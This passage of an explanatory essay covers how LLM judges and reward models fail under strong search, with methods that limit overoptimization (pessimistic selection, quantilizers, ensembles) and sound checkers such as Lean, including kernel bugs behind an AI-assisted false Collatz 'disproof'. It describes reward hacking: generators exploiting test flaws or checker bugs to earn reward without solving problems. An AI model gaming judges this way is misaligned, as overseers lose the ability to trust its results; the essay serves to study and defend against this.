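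Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in a real judge, a GPT-5 model from August 2025. The judge scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. It picked the best response 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice, and achieved 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection.

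Ties were part of the problem. The judge could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and two-thirds of pairs within a prompt received equal scores. When Landesberg had it compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement it achieved rose from 21% to 61%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the test included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response. In a stricter test with four responses, direct comparison did not always help.

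### Confidence in the selected answer

A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the results, so that 90% of the answers it rates at 90% are correct. A judge that is perfectly calibrated on typical answers can still be badly overconfident about the ones it selects.

Suppose two problems are equally common. On the first, the judge rates 90% of the generator's answers 0.9, and all of those are correct. On the second, the generator never succeeds, but the judge still rates 10% of its answers 0.9. All remaining answers to both problems are wrong and are rated 0. Across both problems, 90% of the answers rated 0.9 are correct, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. But with 64 samples per problem, the second problem almost always has at least one answer rated 0.9. The user receives one such answer for each problem, and only half of them are correct.

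A judge given all 64 answers at once could detect the difference, since about 58 get the high rating on the first problem and only about 6 on the second. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, built a judge that uses this kind of information. It is a small neural network that takes the generator's internal activations for all the sampled answers and estimates the probability that each is correct.

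On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this judge had about half the Brier score of a simple network that looked at one answer at a time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the result (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. The judge's estimates were also better calibrated on the answers it selected. When Kim and colleagues restricted the judge to one answer at a time, the advantage disappeared, so it came from comparing answers.

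The gain in accuracy was smaller. On another competition, AMC12, the new judge reached 58.7% accuracy when choosing among 64 answers, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Clear gains began when the judge had 16 answers to choose among. The tests covered only mathematics and generators with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the generator's internal activations, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

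### Labelling the outputs that matter

A random sample of outputs is an inefficient way to check a judge for a large search. Of 1,000 random outputs, only about ten score in the top 1%, where the search chooses between the highest-scoring correct and wrong answers. A developer who plans to use 256 samples per problem would learn more by running that search on many problems and labelling only the selected answers. If 300 selected answers include no wrong ones, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong. The estimate applies to that number of samples, that generator and that mix of problems.

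### Why good judging doesn't guarantee good generation

The satisfiability search used an oracle to find solutions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) does the reverse and turns a generator into a judge. It uses this to prove that if that judge is poor, the generator must make many errors.

Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of wrong ones, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. The judge takes a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the examples are valid outputs from the training data and half are wrong outputs chosen uniformly at random. It accepts an output if the generator's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|. If the training data contain only valid outputs, then

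generator's error rate ≥ 2 · (judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the generator and the training data give to the accepted outputs. The proof counts the two kinds of mistake:

1. Suppose the judge accepts a share f of the wrong outputs. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the generator produces these wrong outputs with a total probability of at least f.
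2. Suppose it rejects a share r of the valid examples. The generator must then give the rejected outputs a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to wrong outputs.
3. The test is half valid and half wrong, so f + r is twice the judge's error rate. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

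For example, a generator with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on half the test, and δ is zero. The bound on the generator's error rate is then at least 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose a generator gives the only right answer 1% of the time and spreads the other 99% evenly over a million wrong answers. The right answer's probability is far above the judge's threshold of one in a million, and each wrong answer's is slightly below it, so the judge makes no mistakes even though the generator is wrong 99% of the time. Filtering the generator's outputs with this judge would find the right answer after about 100 draws on average, but only because the judge never accepts a wrong one.

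A judge's small error rate on Is-It-Valid does not guarantee a small error rate among the outputs it selects. The test picks its wrong examples at random, while a search returns the wrong outputs that the judge rates most highly.

### When experts define the right answer

For some tasks, nobody can check the result when the judge has to decide. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

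The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. If half of all proposals were good, a random choice between two would be good 50% of the time. A judge that picks the good proposal 60% of the time from a pair with one good and one bad would raise this to 55%, and one that does so 77% of the time would raise it to 63.5%.

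With so few pairs, each model's result was uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

The test may underestimate both the researchers and the model. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 also scored higher, 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

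The experts' preferences are a stand-in for which research would succeed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used results as the standard instead. On eight AI research tasks, models designed experiments, saw the outcomes and designed the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models could use feedback from each experiment to correct a poor choice, whereas a judge of proposals has to decide before anyone has run an experiment.

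## Limiting how hard the generator is searched

A judge's accuracy on typical outputs carries over to selected ones if selection changes the outputs only a little. A developer who can't improve the judge can therefore limit the strength of selection. How much selection is safe depends on the size of the judge's errors and on how far selection moves the outputs from the base distribution.

### From typical outputs to selected ones

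Let Δ(y) be the judge's error on output y, meaning the absolute difference between its score and the true score. As before, B(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of y before and after selection, and w(y) = Q(y)/B(y) is its density ratio. Then

average error after selection = Σ Q(y) · Δ(y) = Σ B(y) · w(y) · Δ(y)

≤ √( Σ B(y) · w(y)² ) · √( Σ B(y) · Δ(y)² ).

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square values. The last root is the judge's root-mean-square error on the base distribution, ε. Because B · w = Q, the other root is √C, where C is the average density ratio over the selected outputs. So the average error after selection is at most ε · √C.

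Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely, so C is at most n. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the judge's error is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 for best-of-4. For best-of-100 the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because no error can be larger than 1. The exact value of C for best-of-n is n²/(2n − 1), or about half of n. This tightens the two bounds to 0.15 and 0.71, but the bound still reaches 1 at about 200 samples.

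Two judges can have the same ε and behave very differently. One is off by 0.1 on every output, so its error stays at 0.1 however hard the generator is searched. The other is exactly right on 99% of outputs and gives the top score to the remaining 1%, which are worthless. Its root-mean-square error is also 0.1, but a filter that keeps the 1% it scores highest has C = 100 and returns only worthless outputs. The average error on those outputs is 1, which equals the bound, so nobody can prove a better bound from ε and C alone.

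### A loss that no method can avoid

Huang and colleagues use this inequality to work out how well any selection method can do. They compare the chosen outputs with a target distribution, a better mix of outputs that one would like to reach. C is now the target's average density ratio. They prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, a judge with error ε can leave a loss of at least ε√C/4 in true quality, however much computing is used.

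For example, suppose two groups of answers each make up 4% of a generator's outputs, and the judge scores both groups 0.5. One group is actually worth 0.85 and the other 0.15, while every other answer is worth 0 and scores 0. The judge's root-mean-square error is 0.1. The ideal target returns only the better group, which makes those answers 25 times as likely. But the scores would be the same if the two groups' true values were swapped, so in one of the two cases any method will choose the worse group at least half the time and lose at least 0.35 on average compared with the target.

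Best-of-n often does worse than this limit. For scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that its loss is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / n + ε · √n.

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second rises, because a larger sample also gives the judge more chances to err. With the best choice of n, the loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, while the unavoidable loss shrinks in proportion to ε. If the judge's error is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring C and constant factors. The gap is real, since for every n there is a problem on which best-of-n loses about the larger amount.

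It disappears when the target's largest density ratio is no bigger than its average one. This holds when answers are simply right or wrong and the target keeps all the correct ones in their original proportions. Every correct answer then has the same ratio, one divided by the generator's success rate, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. The largest and average ratios can differ enormously if quality comes in degrees and the target gives much more weight to the very best answers.

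### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-n, the number of samples determines both the computing cost and the strength of selection. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called inference-time pessimism. It aims for the distribution that maximises

average score − β · (C − 1)/2,

where C is the average density ratio of the distribution it returns. The quantity (C − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the base distribution. Penalising it limits exactly the factor by which selection can magnify the judge's error. The best distribution under this penalty multiplies the probability of each output by

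w(y) = (score of y − λ) / β,

or by zero if the score is below λ. The threshold λ is whatever makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm approximates this distribution as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the weights w of these answers average 1.
3. Calculate M, the weight that an answer with the highest possible score would have.
4. Go through N answers, fresh ones or the same ones again, and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first accepted answer.
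5. If none is accepted, return one more random answer.

Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.005. The threshold is 0.9 and M is 20. An answer that scores 0.95 has a 50% chance of acceptance, and one that scores 0.99 has a 90% chance. The search takes 20 draws on average. C is 13.3, so a judge with an error of 0.1 on typical answers has an average error of at most 0.37 on the returned ones. This bound is the same for a budget of 1,000 samples or a million, because extra samples only bring the algorithm closer to a fixed distribution. For best-of-n with a million samples, the same bound is about 71.

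In general, the algorithm's loss is at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β,

where C again refers to the target. If β is too large, the outputs stay too close to the base distribution, which is the second term. If it is too small, the judge's errors have too much influence, which is the third. With β = ε/√C, the whole expression is proportional to ε√C, so the algorithm matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor. It needs roughly √C/ε samples to get there.

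The guarantee has two weaknesses. If accuracy starts above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as the user adds samples, though not below that level. And the right β depends on ε and C, which a user rarely knows.

A KL penalty does not give the same protection, because it depends on the average logarithm of the density ratio. In the heavy-tailed example from the section on best-of-n, the generator with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 has an average density ratio of about 100 million.

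The two penalties also differ in how many draws filtering may need. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the best distribution under a KL penalty can make an answer e^20, or about 500 million, times as likely, and filtering may need that many draws to imitate it. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor is at most about 20.

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level questions in mathematics and chemistry. They drew about 20,000 answers per question and used four reward models as judges. The table shows how much accuracy changed relative to a single random answer when Mistral-7B was the generator.

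| Task and judge | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, smallest judge | −12% | +4% |
| Competition mathematics, smallest judge | −20% | +10% |
| School mathematics, largest judge | +64% | +53% |
| Competition mathematics, largest judge | +102% | +91% |

With the weak judge, pessimism produced a small gain where best-of-n produced a loss, but with the strong judge it gained less than best-of-n. The difference in the last row is within the margin of error. The comparison favours pessimism somewhat, since the researchers reported results for its best β but did not tune n for best-of-n. With a tuned n, the two methods performed similarly. The theory predicts similar performance on tasks like these, where answers are either right or wrong, so the experiments don't test the cases in which pessimism should help most.

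### Quantilizers

Pessimistic selection limits the damage from a judge whose average error is known. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI, gives a weaker guarantee that holds for any judge. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. That distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one is.

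No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so Q(y) ≤ B(y)/q. Let c(y) be the harm that output y does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

Σ Q(y) · c(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ B(y) · c(y).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of sampling from the base distribution directly. If one in a million of a model's scripts deletes the user's files, a quantilizer with q = 1% returns such a script with probability at most 1 in 10,000. This is true even if the judge gives these scripts its highest scores and nobody foresaw the danger.

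Quantilizers also achieve the highest average score of any method with this guarantee. If the limit must hold for every conceivable kind of harm, no output may become more than 1/q times as likely, because the harm might lie in that output alone. Raising the probabilities of the top-scoring outputs to this cap and dropping the rest maximizes the average score, and this is what a quantilizer does.

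The cap also lowers quality, because it limits rare good outputs as well as rare bad ones. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above the generator's mean, assuming a flawless judge and normally distributed quality.

| Fraction q | Limit on expected harm, relative to the base | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1.76 |
| 1% | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 3.37 |
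| 0.01% | 10,000 times | 3.96 |

Each tenfold increase in the permitted harm improves quality less than the one before. A user who fears a rare disaster more than a mediocre answer would therefore stop early.

Best-of-n satisfies the same limit with q = 1/n, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats it as a simple way to build a quantilizer from a language model. It is slightly inefficient, though, because best-of-10 reaches an average quality of 1.54, while a quantilizer with the same cap reaches 1.76. A user could get closer to the quantilizer by drawing 1,000 answers and picking one of the top 100 at random.

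The limit weakens quickly when a system makes many choices. With q = 1/8, one choice makes an action at most eight times as likely, but two separate choices can make a pair of actions 64 times as likely. If the harm comes from the combination, as when two harmless-looking edits together open a security hole, the limit on expected harm also rises to 64 times the base level. Ranking whole pairs and picking from the top eighth restores the factor of eight but lowers the average score. For long sequences, this means judging complete plans, which loses the advantage of stepwise guidance.

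Quantilizers also work badly when ordinary actions are often very good or very bad, as MIRI notes. Suppose a typical trade gains or loses a million dollars with equal probability, so losses average half a million per trade. A guarantee that the quantilizer's average loss is at most ten times that, or five million, is useless because no trade can lose more than a million. With a bad judge, the quantilizer could lose a million every time.

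### How far the training data let you search

Aouad and colleagues work out, for a simplified setting, how much selection a developer's comparisons between answers can support when they are used to train a reward model. In this setting, each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt.

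M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only average quality. However cleverly the developer uses the data, the gain can therefore be no larger than the expected best of about 2pM draws from a normal distribution. A KL budget of K separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). Together,

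gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Raising the KL budget above about log(2pM) can't increase this limit, and it risks overoptimization. The useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as many comparisons raise it by about 4.6 units of KL divergence. If p is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain from 3.3 to 4.5 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit, and the result also holds for noisy comparisons.

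Their experiment found the slow growth in peak gain mentioned in the section on best-of-n. It used 1,000 prompts from the website LMArena, with 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the gold model's verdicts for between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n.

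For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results strongly support slow growth in the peak gain as M increases, but they don't show which of the first two formulas is better for this proxy. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. When noise flipped about a third of the labels, the fit was slightly looser, at about 95% for the smallest proxy.

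The experiment measured the peak gain but not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so the budget rule rests mainly on the theory. The theory is also pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the data give no information about responses that nobody compared. A real reward model learns general features, such as whether an answer addresses the question, and applies them to new responses. A larger p in the formula can approximate this generalization, but nobody can measure p directly.

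### Tuning the search to the judge

If true scores are available for a sample of answers, a developer can estimate the best n instead of relying on a worst-case bound. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method called HedgeTune. It replaces the judge's scores with ranks u between 0 and 1, estimates the average true quality r(u) at each rank, and solves

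∫ r(u) · (1 + n · log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

The left side is the rate at which true quality changes as n increases, so it is zero at the peak. A stronger model or a slow but more reliable judge can provide the true scores, and the developer only has to collect them once.

The method relies on a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point for any bounded true standard, but this is too strong. Suppose the correct answers are those the judge ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n is then right 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and almost always with 10,000. The claim holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the judge's rank rises. This is plausible for many judges, but a developer has to check it, including at the very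 top of the ranking.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one with a probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the relation between judged and true quality for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave roughly 10% higher true quality than best-of-n. In a second test, they trained very small reward models on the verdicts of a larger one. Tuning again found the peak where there was one. Where the small model's scores always conflicted with the larger one's, the best setting was λ = 0, at which the judge has no effect.

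*Best-of-Tails* adapts to each prompt without any true scores. It looks at how the judge's highest scores are distributed and then chooses a weighting between two extremes, exponential weights like those of a KL penalty and linear weights like those of a chi-squared penalty. If high scores are rare, it uses nearly exponential weights, because a cautious rule would seldom pick the few outstanding answers. If many answers score near the maximum, it moves towards linear weights. (The paper calls this second case heavy-tailed, which is not the sense that the term has for errors without an upper limit.)

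In tests with up to 1,024 samples on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, best-of-n often improved and then declined, while the pessimistic method levelled off early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic one and did not decline. But the paper's formula for linear weights leaves out the threshold λ, which Huang and colleagues recalculate for every prompt. Without λ, an answer that scores 1 gets at most twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. If the experiments used this formula for the pessimistic method, it was far more cautious than the original, which could explain why it levelled off early. The estimate of the distribution is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples.

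Judged scores alone can't show whether the judge is wrong. Answers that cluster near the maximum score may be excellent, or they may share a feature the judge overrates. HedgeTune can distinguish these cases because it uses true scores.

An ensemble, a group of separately trained judges, gives some evidence about errors without needing true scores. A cautious version ranks each answer by the lowest score any judge gives it, so an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 loses to one with three scores of 0.7. This works if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are equally accurate and their errors average zero. If the errors are independent, averaging the five scores reduces ε enough to allow five times as many samples under the bound ε√n. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging allows only 1.7 times as many. The correlation among the three frontier models in the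 section on filtering was 0.56. The title of a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite, states that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### What the base distribution has to contain

Every method in this section keeps the outputs near the base distribution, so its safety depends on the generator's. If a coding model exploits a flaw in the tests in one attempt out of 20, a quantilizer with q = 10% may return such exploits half the time. The problem is worse when training has already taught the generator to exploit the judge, because exploits are then typical outputs. Staying close to the model from before that training would be safer, but that model may be much less capable.

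Good answers also have to be reasonably common in the base distribution. If only one answer in a billion solves a problem, a method that makes no answer more than 1,000 times as likely will solve it at most once in a million attempts on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model that imitates a good person. Such a model is very unlikely to try to take over the world but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, and a limit based only on probability treats the two alike. The essay suggests prompting the model to write as an unusually capable person, which makes good answers more common before any selection. Because the prompt changes the base distribution, a developer has to measure again how often the prompted model does harm and how accurate the judge is on its outputs.

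## Judges whose acceptance holds for every input

The last section's limits on search are necessary because the judge accepts some wrong outputs, and a harder search is more likely to find them. A sound judge accepts no wrong outputs, so if a search returns only outputs that the judge has accepted, they are all correct, however large their density ratios. This holds whether they came from one draw, a trillion draws, stepwise guidance or years of training against the same judge.

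A sound judge may still reject correct outputs, but this only adds time. If it rejects half of them, for example, filtering takes twice as many draws on average. In training, wrong answers never earn a reward, so there are no false accepts, even rare ones, for the generator to learn. The judge must still accept some outputs, because one that rejects everything is sound but useless.

### How a proof checker reaches a yes

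Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, with a program that checks them. Suppose the statement is that the square of some whole number is 49.

1. The author writes the statement in Lean's language. Every notion in it, such as "square", has an exact definition there.
2. The author writes a proof or runs a program that searches for one. The search program can be unreliable.
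3. Lean turns the result into a complete proof object, in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. Here, the object contains the number 7 and a justification of 7 × 7 = 49.
4. The kernel, a small part of Lean, goes through the object. It accepts only if every step follows the rules and the whole object proves exactly the original statement.
5. On request, Lean lists the axioms behind the proof. If the author skipped a step with the placeholder `sorry`, the list reveals it.

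Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean accepts a proof only after the kernel has checked it. A faulty search program can therefore waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted.

A "yes" from Lean depends on the kernel, the axioms and the statement. The axioms are the easiest to check, because most mathematicians accept Lean's three standard ones and a reader can see at once if an author has added another. The kernel and the statement have both caused problems.

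### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to check some arguments in one kind of definition, and the proof used this gap to derive a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the proof, because Kumar used an older version with a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Lean's developers had a kernel fix an hour after receiving the report.

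Another soundness bug had come to light a few days earlier. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). It didn't affect the method that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs, but the bug behind the Collatz proof did (*Lean 4.32.2*, 2026).

A bug of this sort would be especially harmful in training because it works for every theorem. A generator that discovered it could earn the full reward on problems it can't solve. But so far, Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

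Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he considers the memory needed to store complete proof objects a serious drawback. De Moura replies that the Collatz proof needed two separate bugs in two programs, so using both checkers still made cheating harder. He is right, but the proof also shows that someone who deliberately searches for two such bugs can find them.

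A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code. The compiler and runtime that turn the code into a working program could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another language, Rust. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in the official kernel. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

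### Results that people can trust without reading the proof

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that you can get from any corner of a polytope to any other along its edges in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the dimension and the number of sides. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that he ran a public online project in 2010 to prove or disprove it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof by one of its models.

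Nobody could check this counterexample by building it and counting steps. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts passes on an AI's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. The Lean kernel instead checked a finite argument that such polytopes exist. Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, believed the result because it had a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof.

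Faisal (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing time the result took, what instructions the model received or how much researchers guided it. If a reward model had selected the proof, we would need such details to estimate the chance that the search had found an invalid proof that the reward model mistakenly accepts. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true regardless of those details.

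The refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 also came with Lean versions. Szeider examined the formal statement in OpenAI's version and found that it correctly expresses the intended result. Its bound on the running time is weaker than the paper's but still subexponential, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation that followed a month later.

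### When the formal statement isn't the intended one

Szeider had to read the statement because the kernel can't check whether a statement says what its author meant. The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An author might write this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and a = b = c = 0 is a solution, so the formal statement is false.

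Nobody can prove this version, so someone who wanted a proof would soon notice the mistake. But if a developer asks an AI system to prove or disprove the theorem, the system can return a one-line disproof, and Lean will correctly accept it.

Searching over many problems makes such cases more common among the results. Suppose a system translates 1,000 open problems into Lean, and 50 of the translations contain an accidental loophole. If it can solve 2% of the faithful versions and 80% of those with a loophole, it will return 19 real solutions and 40 false ones. Although 95% of the translations are faithful, 68% of the accepted results are not about the intended problem. The arithmetic is the same as for a filter on a hard task, with mistranslations in place of false accepts. The remedy takes less work here, because somebody only has to read the 59 solved statements and none of the proofs.

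Reading a statement can still be a lot of work. The Xena Project's post describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter take up about 5,600 lines, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Mathematicians already knew the theorem to be true, and a wrong definition would probably have made it false and therefore unprovable. This argument doesn't work for an open problem, and even for a known theorem it can't rule out a statement that is accidentally too weak.

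The post also gives one of the few measured rates of unfaithful formalization. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results have Lean code. In about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never promised that the code would cover the main theorems. At most about 87% of the formalizations are faithful, and the share could be lower because nobody had systematically checked the definitions in the rest, although the post's author had no reason to expect problems.

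Papers without Lean code are not safer. Fortnow (2026) reports in *OpenAI Math Collection* that three of them have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and that OpenAI had warned that some of the unformalized results might have issues.

A much smaller audit found a similar gap between formal results and how people describe them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 Lean files behind the website's claims. However, 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

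Even if the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid's speed becomes infinite at some points. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system whose task is to turn a written proof into one that Lean accepts can replace a faulty step with a different argument, because the task only requires Lean's acceptance. This doesn't make the Lean theorem any less true, but a mathematician who reuses a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

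Sometimes the difference is deliberate. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the main paper and the Lean proof use different methods to tell the two apart. The Lean theorem covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it doesn't cover the papers' further result that there are infinitely many.

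Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), citing Anthropic's paper, reports that AI models compared the Lean proof of Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with the printed proof. Other instances of the models that wrote the Lean proof also reviewed it. This doesn't make the Lean proof less reliable, because the kernel checks it. But the comparison relies on a learned judge, which may miss the same errors as the models that wrote the proof.

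Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that doing so is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. This worst-case result about all possible texts rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from confirming that one particular statement means what it should.

### Tests, types and partial proofs

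Programs rarely come with a complete formal specification, so most judges of programs fall between a proof checker and a reward model. The table compares five kinds of judge on the list task, where a program must return the numbers that two lists share, sorted and without repeats.

| Judge | What acceptance guarantees | A wrong program that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Nothing about this program | One that merely looks right |
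| Test suite | Correct results on the tested lists | ChatGPT's program, which returns an unordered set |
| Type checker | A list of numbers for every input | One that returns the shared numbers unsorted |
| Partial proof | A sorted list without repeats for every input | One that always returns an empty list |
| Full proof | The right result for every input | None |

A partial proof is sound for the property it covers. No amount of search will produce an accepted program that returns an unsorted list, but a search may well find one that always returns the empty list, which is sorted and has no repeats. A few tests would catch that program, and a type checker would catch the one that returns a set, so the judges complement one another. A program that fails only on lists of more than 1,000 numbers could still pass both the tests and the partial proof.

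If a program has few possible inputs, testing all of them can be as good as a proof. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 inputs, so a computer can try them all.

Random tests can come close to soundness if each has a good chance of exposing any wrong output, however the generator found it. Suppose a program is supposed to multiply two large matrices, A and B, and returns C. The judge picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying the matrices. If any entry of C is wrong, the results have at least a one-half chance of differing. A wrong matrix has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random vector. A search through 1,000 candidates therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of getting a wrong one accepted, provided the generator can't predict the vectors.

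Sunkaraneni and colleagues use a condition of this form for judging steps in a search. Their judge accepts every useful step and rejects each bad one with probability at least 1 − ν. If its verdicts on the same step are independent, a bad step passes all m repetitions with probability at most νᵐ. A fixed test suite doesn't meet the condition, because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

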